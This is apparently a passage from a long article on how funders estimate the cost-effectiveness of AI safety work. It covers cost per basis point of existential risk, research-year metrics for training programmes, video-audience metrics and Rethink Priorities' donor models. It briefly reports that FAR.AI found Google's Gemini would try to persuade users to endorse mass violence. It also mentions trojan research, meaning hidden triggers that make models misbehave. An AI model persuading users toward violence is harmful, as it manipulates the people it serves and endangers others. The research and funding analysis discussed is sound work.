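Bednet estimates get their authority from the rejected experimental methods. Trials can still measure intermediate outcomes, such as whether a fellowship produces more researchers. Training programmes often measure only these outcomes, by counting research years.

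Sempere also found earlier thresholds ranging from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, and suspected that people had confused three questions. The first is how much averting a basis point is worth, which depends on the value of a life and gives an enormous answer. The second is what price would match the best global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000. The third is how little it costs the best available projects to avert a basis point, and this is the one that matters for choosing between projects that reduce existential risk. In Sempere's example, a pair of headphones is worth at least $6,000 to their owner in productivity and mental health, but nobody should pay that much if excellent ones cost less than $500.

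Sempere then proposed three thresholds:

- **Fund enthusiastically below about $5.4 million per basis point.** The community concerned with existential risk has perhaps $3 billion to $15 billion, and Sempere put the total risk at 7% to 30%. At this price the community could spend everything it has and remove the whole risk.
- **Prefer a project to AI safety research if it beats about $27 million.** This is the median of a model that divides the cost of the AI safety community by the risk it has already removed, which Sempere guessed at 0.01% to 2%.
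- **Reject anything above roughly $3 billion.** Sempere imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. If a small donor gets less for the money than that, something has gone wrong.

The middle threshold is about a tenth of Denkenberger's median, partly because it is based on the average researcher so far rather than the next one. Its range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Sempere also counted only the good the community has done, but noted that people close to it helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its net effect might be negative. Denkenberger's $250 million and Impact List's $120 million both fall between the second and third thresholds. By Sempere's rules, such work is not absurdly inefficient, but a donor should look for something cheaper.

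### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes its calculations so that donors can check them. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety charities, even roughly. The researcher Michael Dickens answered that AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, because no one could estimate the effect of a $10 million donation on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough version would use made-up inputs that readers would dispute, and that changing them would greatly change the results. The only rough models Dickens knew of were some that Sempere built in 2021, and Dickens thought more people should try to build them.

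Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, gave a personal view of the other obstacles. One trial that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years. An organisation that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. Zabel also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.

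Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, argued that funders have little incentive to publish their analyses. In a small field, opinions about organisations travel by word of mouth, and few people want to criticise colleagues publicly. Open Philanthropy and Longview will get their money either way, so publishing would bring them little except the risk of embarrassment.

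A Longview staff member replied in the same thread that the organization advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and that its method differs from GiveWell's but "we do use cost-effectiveness estimates". The staff member described the kinds of project Longview investigates but gave no figures. Manifund said it would soon publish some rudimentary results. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and Chen said no others were on the way.

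Some funders explain their grants without estimating the cost per unit of risk reduced. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.2 million in total. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research group that had shown Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests for the European Union's AI Office, but Founders Pledge does not estimate how much harm or risk it will remove.

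Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, thought it might work for an evaluator to state a set of assumptions about AI and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Donors could then choose the assumptions closest to their own, though they would still depend on the evaluator's estimate.

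## Training programmes and videos measured by research years and viewing time

A funder who cannot estimate how a grant affects extinction risk can still estimate what it produces, such as trained researchers or hours of public attention. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and runs courses and competitions to draw people into the field, commissioned models that make such estimates, measuring a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

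### Research years

One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that attackers design to fool a model. The modellers weighted other work against this standard. A professor's year counts as 10, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. Work on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts 10 times as much as work on adversarial robustness, while topics that the Center considers barely relevant count as zero. Work loses 20% of its value for each year that passes before it is done.

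For one participant the formula is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. Scientist-equivalence is the weight of each job the participant might get, multiplied by the chance of getting it. The programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

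*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working for 58 years. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. It therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

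The modellers then replaced these assumptions one group at a time with guesses about real programmes. For a $50,000 scheme that pays undergraduates to do safety research, the result moved like this:

| Step | What goes in | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and cost | About 24 students at $2,000 each, plus $1,900 in fixed costs | 28 | 560 |
| Careers | Chances of a place on a top doctoral programme and then a research job | 130 | 2,600 |
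| Ability and relevance | Average ability, and a move towards topics the Center rates highly | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, dropping out and delay | Mainly the 20% discount | 17 | 340 |

The last step, a 20% annual discount, removes 98% of the value. At that rate, 58 years of research starting two years from now are worth about three years of research today. The modellers chose 20% because new research fields often grow exponentially, so someone who arrives a year early can enlarge the whole field. They also thought 30% was plausible, but acknowledged that other people expect safety work to become more valuable with time because the best of it will need more advanced models. At the modellers' rate, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time. If research instead gained 20% in value each year, one research year today would be worth 0.23 in eight years' time.

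*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the method to three events for working researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both sets of programmes appear below with two comparison cases, in which a funder pays someone to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme and scholarship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
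| Summer course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Comparison: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Comparison: a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
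| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social has by far the highest estimated cost-effectiveness because it cost about $15 per guest. The modellers counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes, over 300 people. Together, those guests supposedly produce 150 extra QARYs, nearly twice what a scientist produces in a year for $500,000. This requires only a very slight change in each guest's research, since the model extends the change over the rest of a career and counts every professor as ten scientists. The modellers did not recommend spending everything on socials, which are hard to scale up.

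The inputs for the trojan prize show how small these changes are. The modellers assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their time on trojans, with a weight of 10, and half on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that the prize moved 2% of the low-weight research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. They got such numbers by asking practitioners for their beliefs about participants' work before and after each programme, then adjusting the answers for consistency. They called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and suggested comparing participants' publications with those of a control group. That comparison would be fairly easy, because researchers publish under their own names.

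Opinions about relevance can change the results by more than three orders of magnitude, almost the whole gap between the best and worst programmes in the table. The modellers also costed a hypothetical prize for work on making AI systems averse to seeking power, a topic they gave a relevance weight of 100 instead of 10. That change, along with a $15,000 cut in prize money, raised the estimate from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million.

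The comparison cases also depend on judgement. The modellers assumed that the funded scientist is 10 times as able as the average researcher and moves to a topic with a weight of 10, which gives 100 QARYs, or 84 after small adjustments. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, found every ability setting at one, and asked where the figure came from. If the scientist has average ability, the comparison case falls to 17 QARYs per $1 million, which is lower than even the summer course.

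QARYs work best for comparing similar programmes. The modellers estimated that the same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes would produce 250 QARYs instead of 360, at less than a third of the cost. Both estimates use the same weights for topics and people, so errors in those weights mostly cancel. The remaining difference is the number of participants, which an organiser can count. Comparisons between students and professionals are much less reliable because the discount rate can reverse them. Even among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members are already doctoral students.

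### New researchers

The best documented estimate for a training programme counts people instead of weighted years. It covers AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams for a few weeks. The organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess the camp, and Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of it.

Of 101 people followed from three online camps, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and published something afterwards, apart from their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8, or 7.9% of the 101. In a survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the 225 participants who did not reply, the rate is 1.6%.

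Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become new researchers. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, pays about $80,000 a year to support an existing safety researcher. At the 1.6% rate, a new researcher would cost roughly $40,000 to $190,000.

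Eight people out of 101 is also a small number, and chance alone could produce it if the true rate were anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The investigators had no group of rejected applicants for comparison, so they judged from each person's career whether they would have become a researcher without the camp. They did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work, and assumed that more safety research is good. Arb's directors were former participants in the camp, a conflict of interest that the assessment discloses.

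Fellowships more often report how many alumni work in the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded organisations or teams. The 80% is not comparable with the camp's 5% to 10%, because people who apply to these programmes are already interested in the field and many would have entered it anyway. In the camp's survey, 71% of respondents worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, but only 17% called the camp pivotal.

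The camp's estimate converts roughly into QARYs. With the Center's 20% discount, the career of an average scientist who starts in two years is worth about three QARYs, without adjusting for low early productivity or people who leave. At $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, the camp would produce 100 to 240 QARYs per $1 million if its alumni studied adversarial robustness, and ten times as many if they studied trojans.

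### Minutes of video

In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare people who explain AI risk to the public. Abramovitch, who allocates some of Manifund's money, did most of the analysis. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three factors are the quality weights:

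- **Audience** is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and mostly between 1 and 10 for real channels. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- **Fidelity** combines how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing explainer of AI safety.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 according to how far the evaluator agrees with the message.

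Abramovitch used creators' own viewing data where they supplied it, and otherwise assumed people watch a third of each video. The costs include a market salary for unpaid creators and are net of advertising income. One video by AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, cost $126,000, and the animation channel Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million in all.

The best results came from two channels that earn money from their audience, AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8, or 24 after weighting for its mostly American audience.

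Creators quickly found errors in the study. Its estimate for Trazzi's TikTok clips was 18 minutes per dollar, but Trazzi calculated 389 using the real viewing time and a lower cost. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, which includes weeks of unpaid work. Even at that cost, the correct viewing time gives 160 minutes per dollar. Miles wrote that the study had left out videos made for another channel and overstated his funding, making his work look 12.5 to 14.8 times less cost-effective than it was. Chen replied that the cost was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

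The quality weights drew as much criticism. Miles's channel had a combined weight of 12, while Trazzi's YouTube channel had 0.2, although Trazzi's second most watched video is an interview with Miles. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Most of these people were at a San Francisco workspace called Mox or a local social event, so the survey mainly measured who is popular among people close to the field. Trazzi, who has two channels, estimated weights at least 10 times as high for both. Anyone can enter different weights in the public spreadsheet, but creators have an interest in the result.

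Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the study, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. By views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked first, with 217, and AI in Context second, with 36. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a clip of less than a minute. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. Since the clips are also many times shorter, the price per minute is fairly similar, which gives Abramovitch's unit some support.

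Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets distributed rather than the number of malaria cases averted. Trials have linked bednets to fewer deaths, but nobody has linked minutes of video to any reduction in risk. Some creators can count what viewers do after watching. A video by the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their political representatives, led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Trazzi reported that a campaign video on the much larger Rational Animations channel had produced far fewer emails. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, surveys readers instead. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and still held the new view later.

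Manifund also has an interest in the result because it funds videos about AI safety. Chen mentioned that it might run a fellowship for creators at Mox, and Mox later advertised a three-month fellowship with 20 paid places. The advertisement estimated that past videos had produced about 120 viewer minutes per dollar and called this "remarkable efficiency". But that average comes from channels that had already found an audience, and Abramovitch had noted that the study measured average, not marginal, cost-effectiveness. Newcomers may do much worse, and a commenter pointed out that a fair estimate of the whole approach would have to include channels that failed.

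### Political work

QARYs do not count the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The Center for AI Safety considers this focus on researchers the unit's most important limitation. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and most of the world's most influential policymakers have probably never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is right, a funder who ranked everything by QARYs would never fund the most neglected work.

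Estimates for political work are much more limited. Dickens, who has donated to the protest group PauseAI US, concluded in *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025) that peaceful protests "probably help", which describes the direction of the effect but not its size. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) predict what organisations would achieve at different levels of funding. For the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, one forecast outcome is that at least two official sources cite work it first released after 1 August 2026. Citations of its best-known report, *AI 2027*, do not count because it came out earlier. Anyone can check for such citations, but an official can also act on a report without citing it.

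## Rethink Priorities' comparisons across causes, 2023 and 2026

Donors cannot use research years or viewer-minutes to choose between an alignment grant and bednets. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, has built two models that compare work across these causes on one scale. The first, released in November 2023, is a web calculator for individual projects. The second, released in 2026, divides a donor's money among funds. Both allow for backfire, in which work meant to reduce a risk increases it. Most of the earlier estimates leave this out. Sempere worries that people close to the AI safety community helped to start the leading AI companies, which would be one way for backfire to happen.

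### One run of the 2023 calculator

Derek Shiller's overview for Rethink Priorities (2023) describes a calculator that uses a Monte Carlo simulation of 150,000 runs and reports results in DALYs averted per $1,000. The user sets the range for each input. In each run, the calculator randomly determines whether the project succeeds, rather than simply multiplying the benefit of success by its probability, so the user can see how often the money would achieve nothing.

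An early set of defaults for an AI misalignment "megaproject", costing $8 billion to $28 billion, works like this:

1. In 97.3% of runs the project has no effect on the risk, and the run records zero.
2. In the other 2.7%, the project lowers the risk of extinction 70% of the time and raises it 30% of the time.
3. The program draws the size of the change. A backfire changes the risk by 30% as much as a success would.
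4. The program decides whether extinction happens in the coming decades. Usually the project makes no difference to this, because humanity would have survived anyway or dies out despite the work, and the run again records zero.
5. In the few runs where the project tips the outcome, the program counts the years of human life gained or lost. It uses a yearly risk of extinction for each later era to decide how long humanity lasts. By default it stops counting in the year 3023 and caps the population at what the Earth can support.

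After the first step, about 4,000 of the 150,000 runs had a nonzero result, with about 2,800 helping and 1,200 doing harm. After the fourth step, fewer than 600 had a nonzero result. The average over all the runs was 154 DALYs averted per $1,000. The calculator gave 21 DALYs per $1,000 for a project just good enough for GiveWell to fund and 719 for campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens.

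Backfires lower this average by only about 13%. For every 100 runs that reach the third step, the 70 successes add 70 units and the 30 backfires subtract 9, leaving 61. But all of these percentages are guesses, and a user who thought backfires were as common and as large as successes would get an expected value of zero.

Some readers objected to the small chance of success, and one thought $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance. The developers replied, in the discussion with Rethink Priorities, that they were "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". They said alignment may be so hard that no sum would solve it, or so easy that the extra money is unnecessary. If its difficulty lies in between, the solution still has to be adopted, and they thought the politics of that were extremely daunting. They accepted that it might be more realistic to assume a higher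 chance of some impact and a lower chance that the impact is good, since a few billion dollars would probably change things.

A commenter multiplied the defaults together and estimated that spending $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the cost is $130 million to $330 million per basis point, a range that includes Denkenberger's median of $250 million. If it means 0.6% of a total risk of, say, 10%, the cost per basis point is ten times as high.

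Another reader noticed that the default project for preventing natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. The developers explained that most of its value came from averting smaller catastrophes, which the calculator also counts. They also said users should put "very little trust" in the default inputs. They had wanted the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but had difficulty agreeing on what these were. A critic answered that many people would use the defaults anyway, which the developers called a fair criticism.

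### Why the average changed sign

When a user extended the time horizon well beyond 3023, the average for an existential risk project could be positive in one batch of 150,000 runs and negative in the next. The average depended on very few runs, and their results differed enormously in size.

If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, it will typically succeed in no more than three of a batch of 150,000 runs. The value of each of those runs depends on how many people live afterwards. The calculator assumes that humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled region grows with the cube of time. Doubling the speed lets people reach eight times as many stars. Over 50,000 years, small differences in the rate of growth lead to huge differences in population.

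If three runs count in a batch of 150,000, and they are worth 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ and −10²² years of life, the batch's average is about −7 × 10¹⁶, and the two successes have no visible effect on it. The largest run, positive or negative, determines the sign. The developers gave a rule of thumb that if a quarter of the runs that count are backfires, about a quarter of batches will have a negative average.

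This instability comes from sampling and disappears after billions of runs. As a quicker fix, a commenter suggested calculating the chance of averting extinction exactly and simulating only the value of the future that follows. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the calculator, later wrote code in his spare time to replace some of the random sampling with direct calculation.

A stable average would still depend on inputs that nobody can measure. Rethink Priorities found that two of them, the time until extinction and the speed of expansion, mattered most. The program also draws each input independently, which could matter even more. If projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would expand fastest, the harm falls where the most lives are at stake, and the expected value could be massively negative. Hardly anyone has studied such correlations.

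One commenter estimated that the calculator's defaults undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because they leave out possibilities such as huge numbers of digital minds. The developers replied that users could enter near-light-speed expansion and a quintillion minds per star. Other commenters pointed out that the calculator counts centuries of benefits from preventing extinction but no long-run benefits from bednets or animal campaigns. This imbalance grows as the time horizon lengthens.

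### Donors who dislike long shots

A project that does nothing in more than 99% of runs can still have the highest expected value, and many donors would hesitate to fund it. Laura Duffy examined what follows from that reluctance in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). Duffy separates three attitudes that people tend to lump together as risk aversion:

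- Some donors dislike the thought that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm.
- Others are wary of odds they cannot estimate with confidence, and give extra weight to the worst of the plausible estimates.
- Others care most about preventing the worst states of the world, such as extinction or vast animal suffering.

The third attitude favours work on existential risk, while the first two count against it. Duffy modelled two kinds of existential risk project, without singling out AI. The "risky" kind has a higher expected value than the "conservative" kind, but it is less likely to have any effect, and it is less certain whether that effect would be good or bad. Each kind appears twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores are powers of ten per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good and −3 means more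 than 1,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference or doing harm (moderate) | Averse to uncertain odds (higher level) | Averse to the worst outcomes (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter-lived | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
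| Conservative, shorter-lived | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first kind of aversion, all four existential risk projects become worse than doing nothing. The moderate level corresponds to a person who would pass up saving 10 lives for certain to gamble on saving 1,000 only if the gamble had at least a 5% chance of success. Someone maximizing expected value would accept any chance above 1%. Duffy chose the moderate level partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted better odds than 5%. Someone who required only a 3% chance would also reject all four projects.

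The sign flips easily because the weighting shrinks a small chance of doing good and raises a small chance of doing harm. For the person who demands 5%, a 5% chance counts as 1%. One simple rule with this property raises every probability to the power 1.54. An invented project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 3 in a million chance of causing one just as large. Under the rule, the chance of averting the catastrophe counts as 2 in 100 million. The chance of avoiding harm falls from 99.9997% to 99.99954%, so the chance of doing harm counts as 4.6 in a million. The harm therefore weighs more than 200 times as much as the help, even though the project is about three times as likely to help as to harm.

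The result is milder for donors who give credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. The conservative projects keep their value even at the higher level of aversion to uncertain odds, while the risky ones still turn negative. That gives funders a reason to prefer projects that are unlikely to backfire, even if their potential benefits are smaller. After this work, Rethink Priorities judged that no argument for favoring one of these decision theories was decisive, and planned to calculate results under several of them as well as expected values.

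### Scoring funds in the 2026 model

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to other funds, and the Donor Compass, a quiz that runs the same model on the user's own values. The model covers eight funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. The AI fund is Longview's Frontier AI Fund. AI ethics work is not on the list, nor is it among the areas Rethink Priorities is considering.

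The researchers first estimate each fund's effects in its own units, such as years of human life or years of suffering averted for hens. They divide the effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. A "worldview" then turns the effects into a single score. It consists of moral weights for each kind of effect, a weight for each period, and an attitude to risk. For each effect the formula is:

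score = moral weight × sum over periods (effect in the period × weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example using data from 31 March 2026. The imagined donor cares only about humans and is not averse to risk. The donor assigns a weight of 1 to a year of life, 0.8 to a year of disability averted, and 0.3 to doubling one person's income for a year. The weights for the six periods are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10.

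GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three, and none after a century. The weighted sum is 11,706 + 865 + 276 + 46, or about 12,900. Adding the gains from less disability and higher incomes brings the fund's total to 20,024.

The biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, scores 1.12 × 10³¹. Nearly all of this comes from the last period, where the modellers count the future generations that extinction would prevent. They put that effect at around 10³² years of life, and a weight of 0.10 reduces it only to 10³¹. By this score, the donor should give all of their $10 million to biosecurity.

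Diminishing returns affect how the model splits a larger budget. It allocates the money in instalments and lowers a fund's score each time the fund receives one. When $100 million is split into instalments of $10 million, the first goes to the biosecurity fund and the second to the nuclear fund, whose score starts at 1.11 × 10³¹. The two funds then roughly alternate, and biosecurity ends with $60 million and nuclear with $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing because its score, 1.10 × 10³⁰, is only a tenth of theirs.

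### Discounting the best outcomes

The same walkthrough then changes one setting, for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic outcomes. The simulations give each fund a range of possible results. For this donor, every result up to the 97.5th percentile keeps its full weight. Above that point the weight is

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

where p is the percentile. The weight falls to 10% at p = 98.25 and 1% at p = 99, and the model sets it to zero at 99.9. Dividing by the average weight keeps the scores on the same scale. These are the scores before and after, with a last column worked out from them:

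| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted | Credence in the risk-neutral view at which the average reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ | 4.4% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ | 4.5% |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ | 96.1% |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | Positive under both views |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 | Positive under both views |

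GiveWell's score hardly changes, because its best outcomes are not much better than its typical ones. The scores of all three catastrophic risk funds turn negative because, according to Rethink Priorities, the most likely outcome of their work counts as slightly harmful under this setting.

The AI fund's loss is 25 times as large as its risk-neutral gain, so "slightly" does not describe it. The discount removes very good outcomes worth roughly 2.8 × 10³¹, leaving about −2.7 × 10³¹. The risk-neutral score of 1.10 × 10³⁰ is the small difference between these two amounts, so an error of about 4% in either would cancel it. For biosecurity, the remaining outcomes total only about −5 × 10²⁹ and the best ones are more than 20 times that in size, so a similar error would change little.

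### Averaging the two views

Most donors are not sure which attitude to risk is right, so the model lets them split their credence, or degree of belief, between worldviews. It then combines the results using an "aggregation method". The walkthrough compares two such methods for a donor with $10 million who gives 80% credence to the discounting view and 20% to the risk-neutral view.

The credence-weighted method divides the money in proportion to the credence in each view, so $8 million goes to GiveWell under the discounting view and $2 million goes to biosecurity under the risk-neutral view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness instead averages each fund's scores across the views and allocates all the money to the fund with the highest average. Biosecurity's average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or 1.8 × 10³⁰, and GiveWell's is about 20,000, so biosecurity gets all $10 million.

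Rethink Priorities comments that the 80% credence on the sceptical side "makes no practical difference", because the risk-neutral scores are so much larger than the sceptical ones, which it puts at around 10,000. That is the size of GiveWell's sceptical score. The sceptical scores of the catastrophic risk funds are just as astronomical as their risk-neutral ones, but negative, so the split does matter for them. If c is the credence in the risk-neutral view, the AI fund's average is positive only when

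c × 1.10 × 10³⁰ > (1 − c) × 2.71 × 10³¹

which gives c > 27.1 ÷ 28.2, or 96.1%. At 20% the average is −2.1 × 10³¹, which makes a grant to the AI fund vastly worse than burning the money. The same sum for biosecurity gives 0.518 ÷ 11.718, or 4.4%. A donor with 50% credence in each view who averages the scores should therefore regard biosecurity as excellent and AI safety as extremely harmful. The two funds' risk-neutral scores differ only tenfold, and it is the weight of the AI fund's bad outcomes that drives them apart.

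These thresholds apply to one dataset and to a donor who gives some weight to the period beyond 500 years. They also depend on averaging. Under the credence-weighted method, the AI fund's negative score does not count against it, because the money assigned to a view that rates a fund poorly goes to something else. Even so, the AI fund receives nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples. The last example adds a worldview that gives weight to animals, and it splits $100 million into 40% for animal welfare, 27% for biosecurity, 18% for nuclear weapons and 15% for GiveWell.

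### Where the money goes

The Cross-Cause Fund combines 14 worldviews and several aggregation methods, and it includes the AI fund. Its recommended split at launch gave 46% to animal welfare. In August 2026 a commenter on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement objected that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk got about a third of the fund, twice as much as public health. These proportions add up to 100% only if "AI risk" covers all three catastrophic risk funds. In that case the split is about 46% for animal welfare, 36% for catastrophic risks and 18% for global health, and the AI fund's share is less than a third.

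According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, the first distribution came to more than $700,000. Under the recommended split, about $250,000 of that would have gone to the three catastrophic risk funds. That split assumes a budget of $200 million, at which diminishing returns push money towards each worldview's second and third choices. The first distribution was smaller than a single $2 million instalment, so the money distributed so far is spread more widely than the model would spread it if that were the whole budget.

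### Criticism and revisions

Clara Torres Latorre asked whether the split depends on giving any weight to the period beyond 500 years. Duffy, who also worked on the 2026 model, agreed that it can, because any weight meaningfully above zero produces enormous positive or negative scores for the catastrophic risk funds. A highly risk-averse person who gives the far future a 1% weight might avoid some of these funds because they could raise existential risk. Duffy added that the fund does not rely on one choice of weight. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together receive 30% of the credence, ignore everything more than a century away.

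Duffy also acknowledged that the far-future figures assume a "time of perils", in which existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a much lower level if humanity gets through the present period. If the risk stays high, humanity probably will not last long enough to reach enormous future populations, and preventing a catastrophe now is worth much less. Rethink Priorities adopted the assumption partly because it makes the mathematics manageable and partly because it is common among people who work on these risks. Duffy said the analysis could be improved by considering other patterns of risk.

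Chris Leong doubted that so much money should go to animal welfare when AI may soon transform the world. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the scores of all the other funds by 40% to allow for this. Asked where the 40% came from, Davis said it was based on personal judgement and informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories, and not on a rigorous model.

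Raising the cut to 90% made little difference to the AI fund's share. It lowered the total for catastrophic risks because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Davis explained that even if other funds become less cost-effective, a donor still needs a certain attitude to risk to back something unlikely to succeed. The AI fund's share therefore depends more on the worldviews' attitudes to risk than on how much AI might disrupt everything else.

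Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about the backgrounds of the people who built the model. By Laing's count, made with Claude's help, half of the research team had previously advocated for animal welfare and nobody had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the people Laing listed were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that specific objections to the inputs would be more useful. Laing thought it was fair to scrutinize both the team and the inputs, since the model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions and no other group is doing this work. Rethink Priorities discloses that GiveWell has paid it for research and that its own funders include Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Longview and the Navigation Fund alone run four of the eight funds that Rethink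 Priorities rates.

Vasco Grilo found a more technical problem. The estimate for campaigns against caged hens used the average number of hens helped per dollar in the past, not the number an additional dollar would help. Duffy agreed that the marginal number was the right one to use but said the team had not found a good estimate of it. The team had cut the figure from one of its two sources by 70%, guessing that new money does that much less good than past money, but had not cut the other. Checking Grilo's question also revealed a typo in the published range, which should have been 3.6 to 29 hens per dollar, not 3.6 to 22. If the marginal effect is this hard to estimate for hens, where campaigners can count the birds that leave cages, the estimate for AI grants must be far weaker.

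By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had changed several features that critics had questioned. Its *Methodology* replaces the general 40% cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. It splits the weight for each period into two parts, one for effects that fade with time and one for doubt about whether distant effects are good or bad. Distrust of extreme results is now a separate setting from risk aversion, and the number of aggregation methods has fallen from nine to six.

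### What Rethink Priorities calls uncertain

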